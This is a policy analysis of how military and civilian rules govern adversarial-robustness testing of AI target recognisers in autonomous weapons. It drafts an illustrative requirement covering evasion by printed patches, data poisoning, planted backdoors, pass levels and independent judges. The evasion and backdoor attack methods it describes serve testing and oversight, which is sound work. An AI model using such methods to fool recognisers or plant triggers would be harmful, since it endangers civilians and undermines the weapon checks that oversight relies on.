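Testers work from manuals that rank below the directive. The most important for adversarial attacks is the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), numbered 5000.101, which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live fire testing traditionally means shooting at a vehicle or aircraft to see whether it survives. The manual extends this to attacks on AI, so live fire testing "must" include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". It lists poisoning and evasion explicitly, as Article 15 does, but without the words "where appropriate", and it fills the directive's gap on poisoning.

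The glossary's definitions are uneven. "Evasion" covers deliberate attempts to deceive an AI system, which would include painted netting and probably decoys. "Data poisoning" usefully includes tampering with test data. But "extraction" is defined as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which describes an ordinary use of AI rather than the theft of a model. The glossary has no entry for "counter-AI techniques", so a programme office should define both this term and "extraction" in its test plan.

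Testing the whole weapon is compulsory, but testing the model by itself under attack is optional, because the manual lists it among things that testing "may" include. That is the right priority for judging the danger to a bus, but testing the model separately helps engineers find out why a weapon failed.

The manual's best protection against gaming of the tests is its rule on data. Testers share one test set with the developers but keep a second, independent set to themselves. This second set must share no examples with the other datasets, and it includes situations unlike those in the training data. The programme manager must also give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, which would help them prepare a white-box attack.

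Developers and testers get no pass level. The test strategy must include metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall", and these need care. Precision is the share of positive answers that are right:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives).

Suppose the recogniser labels 380 of 400 military vehicles and 4 of 400 civilian ones "military". Its precision is 380/384, or 99 per cent. In a district with 100 military and 4,000 civilian vehicles, the same error rates would produce 95 correct "military" labels and 40 wrong ones, and precision would fall to 70 per cent. A supplier could meet a precision limit by testing with few civilian vehicles, so the requirement has to specify the mix of vehicles in the test or, better, limit the false-target rate directly.

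The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature, so the systems that testers understand least have the fewest compulsory tests. A drone steered by a model that reads text in images, like those fooled by misleading signs in simulation, would probably be excluded.

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), in force since February, has stricter rules on honest testing than on AI. Teams independent of the developers must do the testing. They may not leave out a component or change the plan because they know the component will fail, and they must record every deviation from the plan. A working group helps write cyber requirements that are measurable and testable. On AI, however, the manual only calls for testers to "consider" poisoning and model extraction. It covers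 attacks through cyberspace, so a supplier could argue that it does not apply to a printed panel on a bus.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is advisory and describes itself as "not a directive". It recommends 29 methods, including adversarial testing, which takes up about two of its roughly 190 pages. According to its summary, requirements for autonomous systems are often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined", so the problem is well known inside the Pentagon.

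| Document | Compulsory | Optional | Where the pass level comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 (December 2024) | Poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction in live fire tests, and a test set that developers never see | Attacks on the model by itself | The programme's own requirements |
| Autonomy guidebook (September 2025) | Nothing | Adversarial testing | It can't impose one |
| Cyber manual (February 2026) | Independent testers, no omission of parts expected to fail, a record of deviations | Considering poisoning and model extraction | The programme's own requirements |

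All three leave the number for someone else to set. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 may make assessment more uniform. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it calls for a standardised framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. Even if the framework sets no pass level for weapons, it could give programmes a common way to report how systems perform under attack.

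### When a result stops counting

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The directive calls for a new senior review when a modified weapon goes beyond what the officials approved. It lists changes to the algorithms, missions, environments, targets and "expected adversarial countermeasures" as relevant.

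That last item has no counterpart in the Act's definition. An army that modified the aircraft for a war against an opponent known to print patterns would have to consider whether the old approval still covered it, even if the change were small. But the rule applies to modified versions of a weapon, so if the enemy changes its methods while the aircraft stays the same, the wording doesn't clearly require a new senior review.

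| What happens | AI Act | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the recogniser | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | New senior review if the algorithms differ substantially, and otherwise tests that safety features still work |
| The army modifies the aircraft because it expects new enemy patterns | The same rule as for retraining | New senior review if the expected countermeasures differ substantially |
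| The enemy adopts a new pattern and nobody changes the aircraft | No new assessment, but the provider has to correct a system that no longer complies | Probably no new senior review, but monitoring may lead to more tests |
| Time passes | A notified body's certificate expires after four or five years at most, while self-assessments have no expiry date | Approvals have no expiry date |

The third row matters most for adversarial robustness, and the directive addresses it through monitoring. The service that owns the weapon must notice when changes in the "operational environment" call for more testing, and a new enemy pattern would presumably count as such a change.

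Two of the manuals go further. The 2024 Department of Defense manual requires the programme manager to set, in advance, the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding. The Department of War cyber manual lists new attack methods and emerging threats among its triggers, so advances in attacks are enough to call for a new assessment, though only of cyber risks. A drafter could apply the same trigger to printed patterns by requiring a retest within a fixed number of days after anyone demonstrates an attack that works on the recogniser or a similar model.

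In GAO's survey, three of ten officials responsible for military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, KJZZ reported. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

Too many triggers for retesting would also cause trouble, especially for a model that the army retrains overnight. The Act lets a provider whose system keeps learning describe future changes in the original assessment, and changes within that description don't count as substantial. The officials who approve the aircraft could similarly clear retraining in advance, subject to automatic tests, and reserve the full review for a new kind of model, camera or enemy method.

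By contrast, a September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use "unless a material change creates new risk", according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also asks for legal reviews within ten days and allows interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The department has since issued a corrected version (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so programmes should work from that text.

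Avoiding duplicate reviews makes sense when two services buy the same gun for the same job. But a new enemy trick may not count as a "material change" if the gun itself hasn't changed. Many counter-drone weapons that defend bases are also exempt from senior review. If "material change" is read narrowly, such a weapon might not be reviewed again even after the enemy had learned to fool it.

### Independence and capacity

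The officials who approve US weapons are more senior than a civilian company's compliance staff, and they don't profit from the sale. But they all answer to the Secretary of Defense, who may want the weapon quickly. The cyber manual has a similar weakness. An independent team recommends whether to accept a product, but the programme manager, who is also responsible for the schedule, decides how to act on its advice.

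The main counterweight has been the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to about 45, saying that some of its work was redundant. The directive and Manual 5000.101 still rely on it to set standards for operational tests, approve test plans, rule on exceptions and direct retesting after changes. With half the staff, the office can still approve test plans, but it will find it harder to notice that a plan for the recogniser uses one weak pattern, because this takes a specialist with time to read the details.

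The National Academies committee recommended in 2023 that the Air Force appoint a senior officer or official as its champion for AI testing. The champion could push for staff and test ranges, but would be a poor substitute for outside testers because they would belong to the service that wants the weapon.

A proposed new command could bring testers and users closer still. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal for a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and its own authority over operational testing. Testers who work alongside the units that fly the aircraft would know how crews use it and could repeat a trial within days. They would also report to a commander whose reputation depended on fielding autonomous weapons. The Pentagon still aims to set up such a command by October 2027,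 but support in Congress looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

Small procedural rules can also bias a decision. Under the counter-drone memorandum, an official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. *ExecutiveGov* mentions no such duty for an official who approves one. In January, Hegseth defended speed in general terms, arguing that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reported. An official who agrees with him could still ask that approvals require a signed explanation too. A signed approval stating the false-target rate under attack would take a few minutes to write and would record who accepted that rate.

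### What secrecy hides, and what a reviewer can ask for

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a given weapon passed its review, was exempt or received a waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Just Security notes that the US military does not appear to field offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but that the department has never said so directly.

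Civilian files are not public either, since they contain trade secrets, but a market surveillance authority, which has no part in selling the product, can open them. A defence ministry could get much of the same benefit by giving a parliamentary committee or an audit office with security clearance the right to see test reports and waivers. GAO's audit shows that auditors with such access can find problems without revealing how a weapon works.

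Somebody with access can find signs of weak judging in ordinary documents such as waivers and test reports. A waiver with no end date suggests that nobody plans to do the missing review. A test report may give 97 per cent accuracy in clear weather on unaltered vehicles but omit enemy action. The directive requires testing beyond such friendly conditions.

Failures are harder to see when they are left out of the report. Suppose the recogniser labels 12 of 400 patterned civilian vehicles as military, three times the permitted 4. The supplier then discards 40 trials, including 9 of the 12 errors, because of glare on the lens. The report shows 3 errors in 360 trials, or 0.8 per cent instead of 3 per cent, and the recogniser passes. The glare may have been real, but the reviewer should ask who discarded the trials, whether they already knew the results, and whether glare on the lens would stop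 the weapon from firing in a war.

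## A worked draft of a military robustness requirement

The draft below is for the invented vehicle recogniser, and its wording and numbers are only illustrative. A real drafter would take the limits on the attacker from military intelligence and agree the pass levels with the officials who approve the weapon. Each step adds clauses, and earlier clauses stand unless a later step changes them.

Each part has a label showing where it comes from. "Civilian" means the AI Act or NIST, "military" means a defence text, and "neither" means the drafter has to find it in research or decide it.

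### The starting sentence

The draft begins with the sentence in Article 15(5), as the European Commission publishes it, that names the attacks. Adapted to a contract, it reads:

> 1\. Where appropriate, the supplier shall take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

This part is civilian. It rules out a supplier who has never considered poisoning, but it rules out no test result, however bad.

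### The attacker's means

The next step adds a threat model with NIST's headings for the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It also removes "where appropriate" from clause 1, because the Department of Defense directive makes no such exception to its duty to resist attacks, and "model flaws", because a flaw is not an attack.

> 1\. The supplier shall take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the attacks in clause 2, and shall record each measure.
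>
> 2\. The attacks are:
> - evasion, by an attacker who knows the recogniser's parameters, training data and defences, and who wants the weapon to attack civilian vehicles or spare military ones. The attacker can cover up to 5 per cent of a civilian vehicle's visible surface with printed material, or up to 25 per cent of a military vehicle's visible surface with printed material, paint or netting.
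> - data poisoning, by an attacker who can place up to 100 altered vehicles where the developer will photograph them, but cannot choose their labels.
> - model poisoning, by an attacker who controls the pre-trained model until the developer receives it.

The draft takes its headings from civilian work but not its quantities, because Vassilev and colleagues give none. Under the draft, the supplier can no longer dismiss a bad result by arguing that the patterns were too large or that the test team knew too much. The coverage limits for lorries and buses differ because an army can cover its own lorries as it likes, while a bus under too much printed material would no longer look like a bus to anyone.

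The draft drops confidentiality attacks from the list because, under the evasion entry, the attacker already has everything that model extraction could yield. A drafter who also wants to keep the training photographs secret should put that in the security requirements.

Researchers often set tighter limits on the attacker. *ARMOR* allows a single patch, which must lie on the object and be ready before the test images exist. The draft keeps the conditions on placement and timing but allows several panels, because an enemy can print more than one. *ARMOR* also observes that realistic patches resemble plausible variations in an image more than arbitrary changes to its pixels. A supplier's score against pixel changes therefore cannot replace trials under clause 2.

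### An enemy who adapts

Clause 2 limits the attacker, but a lazy test team could stay within those limits by taping one old pattern to every vehicle. Clause 3 turns the directive's phrase about adaptive adversaries into an instruction to the testers:

> 3\. The test team shall design its attacks to beat this recogniser's defences and shall revise any attack that fails. It may use any method within the limits of clause 2, and may add decoys and jammers that the enemy has.

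The adaptive enemy, decoys and jamming are the military elements of the requirement, while the demand that attacks target the defence itself is civilian. Vassilev and colleagues recommend such attacks, and the directive's wording does not require them. Clause 3 rules out using only published attacks, and it rules out testing jamming and patterns only in separate trials, which would not show their combined effect.

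### What counts as an error, and how many

So far the team knows how to attack but not what to count.

> 4\. A trial is one approach to one vehicle by the complete weapon, without a live warhead. A decision to attack a civilian vehicle counts as a false target. A decision not to attack a military vehicle counts as a missed target, even if the weapon attacks a decoy instead.

The event that matters is a military one, taken from the directive's definition of an unintended engagement, but the separate count of missed targets is neither military nor taken from that definition. Clause 4 rules out a report that gives only the recogniser's accuracy on single images. It also settles the case in which the weapon picks an inflatable tank instead of the real one beside it.

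> 5\. The recogniser passes if the weapon attacks no more than 2 of 628 civilian vehicles and misses no more than 48 of 200 military vehicles.

No civilian or military text in force supplies either of the numbers in this clause, or a method for choosing them. If the trials are independent, a pass supports a false-target rate below 1 per cent and a missed-target rate below 30 per cent, each with 95 per cent confidence. The clause rules out a recogniser that mislabels half the buses, and one that avoids false targets by answering "uncertain" to everything.

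The supplier has to aim for a false-target rate well below 1 per cent to be reasonably sure of passing. A recogniser with a true rate of 0.2 per cent would stay within the limit of 2 about 87 per cent of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would do so only about 39 per cent of the time. Bidders will include the risk of failing in their price.

### The trial plan

> 6\. The test team shall have 60 days, practice vehicles, and full access to the recogniser as installed and to its training data. The team shall then finalise one disguise for each type of vehicle. The scored trials shall use each vehicle only once, and neither the team nor the supplier may have used it before. The trials shall take place in daylight and clear weather, at 500 to 1,500 metres, with at least 50 pixels across each vehicle. The team shall choose the type of half the civilian vehicles and the position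 of every vehicle. The judge shall draw the weapon's routes at random, and may discard a trial only before seeing its result.

The draft's requirements for fresh vehicles and access to the model follow the Department of Defense manual on testing AI-enabled systems, which tells testers to withhold a test set and to seek contract terms that give them the model's trained parameters. The phrase "as installed" also follows the manual, under which testers consider how compressing a model to run on a smaller computer affects it.

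The draft separates the team's choices from the judge's. An enemy decides where to park a disguised bus but not how the aircraft approaches it, so the team chooses the parking place and the approach is left to chance. *AdvScene* (2026), a study of how to evaluate printed patches, explains that a patch is fixed once someone has put it up, and that its effect then depends on the camera's path, the object's pose and distance, and the surroundings. The study tests one fixed patch from many controlled viewpoints in a digital reconstruction of a real scene. A team could do the same during its 60 days to find the best parking places before it pays for any flights.

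Letting the team choose the type of half the vehicles addresses a weakness in clause 5. If only 20 of the 628 vehicles were buses, a recogniser could pass while attacking 2 of those 20, and an enemy who discovered this would disguise only buses. With 314 vehicles of the team's chosen type, 2 errors support an error rate below about 2 per cent even for that type.

Trials with vehicles say little about backdoors, so poisoning needs a test of its own:

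> 7\. The test team shall plant backdoors in 20 of 40 copies of the recogniser. At least half of the backdoors shall use triggers other than printed patches. The supplier's inspection shall identify at least 18 of the 20 backdoored copies and wrongly flag no more than 2 of the 20 clean copies.

The duty to test for poisoning is a military one and comes from the manual, but this test method is not military and does not come from the manual. The condition about triggers is a response to *AutoDetect* (2025), which presents a method for finding poisoned images in military training data. The researchers tried it on three patches and expect it to do badly against poisoning that uses no patch. They also report a lack of military datasets with physical patches, which take a lot of time to make. The buyer would therefore probably have to pay for new photographs.

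Clause 7 rules out a supplier who checks only that a file has arrived intact. Its standard is modest, because finding 18 of 20 is evidence only for a detection rate of at least about 72 per cent.

### The judge and the expiry date

> 8\. An operational test agency that reports to neither the supplier nor the programme office shall act as judge. It shall run the trials and sign a report that lists every attempt, including failed ones. A waiver shall name the missing trials and end within 90 days.
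>
> 9\. A pass lapses after 12 months. It lapses at once if the developer retrains the recogniser outside a procedure that the judge has cleared, or if the army changes the camera. It lapses 90 days after anyone demonstrates a working attack on this recogniser or a similar model. Only passing the trials again restores it.

The requirement for an independent tester comes from military sources, since the AI Act lets most providers of stand-alone systems assess their own compliance. The time limit on waivers adapts the Act's emergency rule. Clause 9 takes the idea of an expiry date from civilian rules, under which notified bodies' certificates expire, and takes the trigger for new attacks from military sources. The lengths of all the periods in the draft come from neither civilian nor military sources.

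Clause 8 prevents a programme manager from dropping a trial after seeing a bad score, and clause 9 prevents a weapon from flying for ten years on the basis of one month's good results. The 90-day schedule is tight, because the team's preparation takes 60 days and leaves 30 for 828 approaches, or about 28 a day.

### A check against a published framework

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues from the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University describe a process for US defence programmes. The developer first writes down the claims people must be able to rely on and the evidence each claim needs. It then tests, improves and retests the system until the responsible people accept that the evidence supports the claims, and keeps this case valid while the system is in service.

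Clauses 2 to 8 cover the first two phases fairly well. In the third, the draft has retesting but lacks three of the framework's activities, namely control over which version each unit uses, a response to incidents, and a way of passing on what went wrong. One more clause fills most of that gap:

> 11\. Every weapon of the type shall carry the version of the recogniser that passed. The army shall report any attack on a civilian vehicle to the judge and to all units with the weapon within 10 days. Until the judge has examined the case, every weapon of the type needs an operator's confirmation under clause 10.

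The number 10 is for the consequences of failure, described below. The version control is military, while the ten days are borrowed from the AI Act's civilian deadline for reporting a death. Some commanders would find the requirement's last sentence intolerable during a campaign. They could ask for a shorter examination, but without some such rule the same pattern could work against the whole fleet before the report arrived.

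Kapusta and colleagues also give a reason for having one judge see all the evidence. In their example, a security team looks only for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanics are reliable, and neither notices that a printed patch could make the robot move dangerously.

The draft is stricter than the framework in two places. First, the buyer sets the criteria for acceptance, whereas the framework prescribes no acceptable level of performance or risk and leaves developers to establish the criteria. Second, the list in clause 8 would at least show the approving officials how many attempts there had been. Under the framework, developers repeat the process until they obtain acceptance, which is sensible engineering, but repeated attempts make it more likely that a system passes by chance.

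### What each source supplied

| Clause | Civilian | Military | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Duty | Named attacks, five kinds of measure | No "where appropriate" | |
| 2. Threat model | Goal, capabilities, knowledge | | All quantities |
| 3. Adaptive enemy | Attacks aimed at the defence | Adaptation, decoys, jamming | |
| 4. Measure | | Unintended engagement as the event | Missed targets as a separate count |
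| 5. Pass level | | | Both limits |
| 6. Trials | | Withheld test cases, access to the model | Time, viewing conditions, who chooses what |
| 7. Poisoning | Definitions of the attacks | Duty to test | Planted backdoors, limits |
| 8. Judge | End date for waivers | Independent test agency | Length of a waiver |
| 9. Retest | Expiry of a pass | New attacks as a trigger | All periods |
| 10. Failure | | Operator's input | Conditions for each remedy |
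| 11. Service | Reporting deadline | Version control, incidents | Fleet-wide restriction |

The trials could still go ahead without the civilian column. The Department of Defense manual also names poisoning and evasion, but it offers no scheme for describing what the attacker knows and can do, so the team and the supplier would have to settle that themselves. Without the last column, the requirement would still name the attacks and provide for independent testers, but no recogniser could fail it.

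### Two test results

Two suppliers submit recognisers, and both complete every trial.

| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False targets, of 628 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Missed targets, of 200 | 41 | 10 | 48 |
| Right decisions, of 828 | 786 (94.9%) | 809 (97.7%) | None |
| Planted backdoors found, of 20 | 19 | 19 | 18 |
| Clean copies wrongly reported, of 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Result | Pass | Fail | |

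B makes more right decisions than A and lets far fewer tanks escape. A buyer who compared average accuracy would choose B, and under clause 1 alone its supplier could defend that choice. But B attacked nine civilian vehicles, all of them buses, the type the test team had chosen. If the weapons approached 2,000 disguised civilian vehicles during a campaign, in the same mix as in the trials, B would attack about 29 of them and A about 3, at the rates seen in the trials.

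A passed, but an army that relied on it would still let about a fifth of disguised tanks through. Whether that is tolerable is a military judgement, which officials made before the trials when they set the limit of 48.

### What a failure leads to

> 10\. Without a valid pass, the weapon may attack only after an operator has confirmed the target, and only if the weapon and operator together meet clause 5. If it loses contact with the operator, it shall not attack. The approving officials may return the recogniser for redesign, or permit a narrower use that has passed its own trials.

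B may be quick to redesign. Its supplier can set the recogniser to require stronger evidence before it reports "military". This would make B miss more targets, but it can miss another 38 and still pass. The team then has to design new disguises to attack the new version, since the old ones might fail only because the supplier has seen them.

The supplier might propose using B only where no buses run, but this narrower use is more doubtful and would need new trials in which the team chose a different vehicle type. B made no errors on the other 314 civilian vehicles, which would normally support an error rate below 1 per cent, but the team had put most of its effort into buses, so the other types faced a weaker attack. An enemy can also drive a bus into any area. The counter-drone memorandum that ExecutiveGov describes allows interim approvals for manageable risks, but a failure under clause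 5 should not count as manageable until those trials are over.

The third outcome, an operator's confirmation, has a basis in the directive. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended, the directive requires it to end the engagement or obtain the operator's input. Just Security describes Altius drones whose operators reportedly already confirm each attack. Under clause 10, the judge would show operators what B's camera saw, at the speed of a real mission. The operators would have to reject at least seven of the nine buses without also rejecting too many tanks.

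Confirmation fails where the enemy can jam the link, and jamming is one of the main reasons for building autonomous weapons. Under clause 10, a jammed weapon without a valid pass is useless, so commanders will press for an exception. Official thinking may be shifting in their favor. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If that practice changed, a requirement that relied on confirmation would lose its easiest remedy, so the drafter should write the condition into the contract rather than leave it to doctrine.

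### How the draft could go wrong

#### Training to the test

A supplier who knows the test can prepare for it. Some preparation is welcome, such as the *ARMOR* method, which puts random patches on objects during training to make the detector more robust. Preparation does harm when the supplier trains on the same disguises that the team will use. Clause 3 helps prevent this by setting limits instead of listing attacks, and clause 6 helps by having the team work on its own vehicles. Once the supplier receives the team's disguises to repair a failure, the next test needs new ones. The manual likewise recommends that the requirements define how the withheld test set will grow over time.

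It is harder to stop suppliers from designing only to the limits. A supplier could build a recogniser that resists patterns covering 5 per cent of a bus but fails at 6 per cent. The buyer can add 50 trials at 10 per cent that appear in the report but don't count towards the result. The approving officials can then see how sharply performance drops beyond the limit.

#### Telling the enemy what works

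Publishing the limits or a test report would help an enemy, so the public rule should have a classified annex. The public part would contain the duties, the definitions, the judge's role and the consequences of failure. The annex would contain the quantities in clause 2, the viewing conditions, the pass levels and the team's disguises. It would also contain any narrower permission, because an enemy who learned of an order to avoid areas with buses would know what to disguise. The format has a precedent in NSPM-11, which also requires a classified annex, according to Hoodline's *Trump fast tracks military AI vows it will not trample rights* (2026).

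The public part can require the annex to contain a number for every quantity in clauses 2, 5, 6 and 7, fixed before the first scored trial, so that a ministry cannot leave the annex empty. An auditor with clearance could publicly confirm that the numbers exist and when officials approved them, without revealing any. Outsiders still could not tell whether the numbers are good enough, however the requirement is worded.

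The supplier and the testers need the annex early. CNAS (2025) recommends that program offices share information such as adversarial threat models and keep revising their metrics with testers and operators. Revision stops being useful once the pass level is adjusted to fit the results. Program offices can avoid this and still revise the metrics if only the approving officials can change them after the first senior review.

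#### A level that stands still

Some parts of the draft will go out of date sooner than others. Two attacks on 628 civilian vehicles will be as bad in five years as they are now, so there is little reason to change clause 5. The 5 per cent in clause 2 could be out of date as soon as an enemy finds a better way of covering vehicles, and a team's methods could be out of date within months.

If nobody reviews the annex or repeats the trials, the pass expires and the weapon needs an operator again. This gives officials who want to keep the weapon autonomous a reason to do the work on time. The draft uses expiry rather than the usual annual review because officials can miss a deadline, as they seem to have done with the White House order to update Directive 3000.09.

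#### Trusting a pass too much

A pass shows that one team, in 60 days and within certain limits, could not make the weapon attack more than 2 of 628 civilian vehicles. People will shorten this to "robust". That shorthand could spread between services, because the counter-drone memorandum requires approvers to reuse existing test results for commanders facing the same threat. Requiring the judge to state the limits, the time allowed and the expiry date in the same sentence as the result would partly fix this.

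CNAS warns that technical measures may not correlate with performance in operations. Clause 4 reduces that risk by requiring tests of the complete weapon, but range trials still differ from war. The manual requires testers to support monitoring in service, including automatic ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version. Together with clause 11, this requirement would limit how long an unexpected weakness could keep causing deaths.

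The requirement would not prevent the first deaths, and no redrafting could change that. Vassilev and colleagues point to theoretical limits on defences against attack, but still see value in testing before deployment because it can prevent many attacks and make the rest too difficult or time-consuming for some attackers. They add that organisations relying on a model in high-stakes settings may need safeguards other than testing. For this weapon, one such safeguard is for the commander to keep it away from places where a disguised bus is likely to appear, even while its pass is valid.
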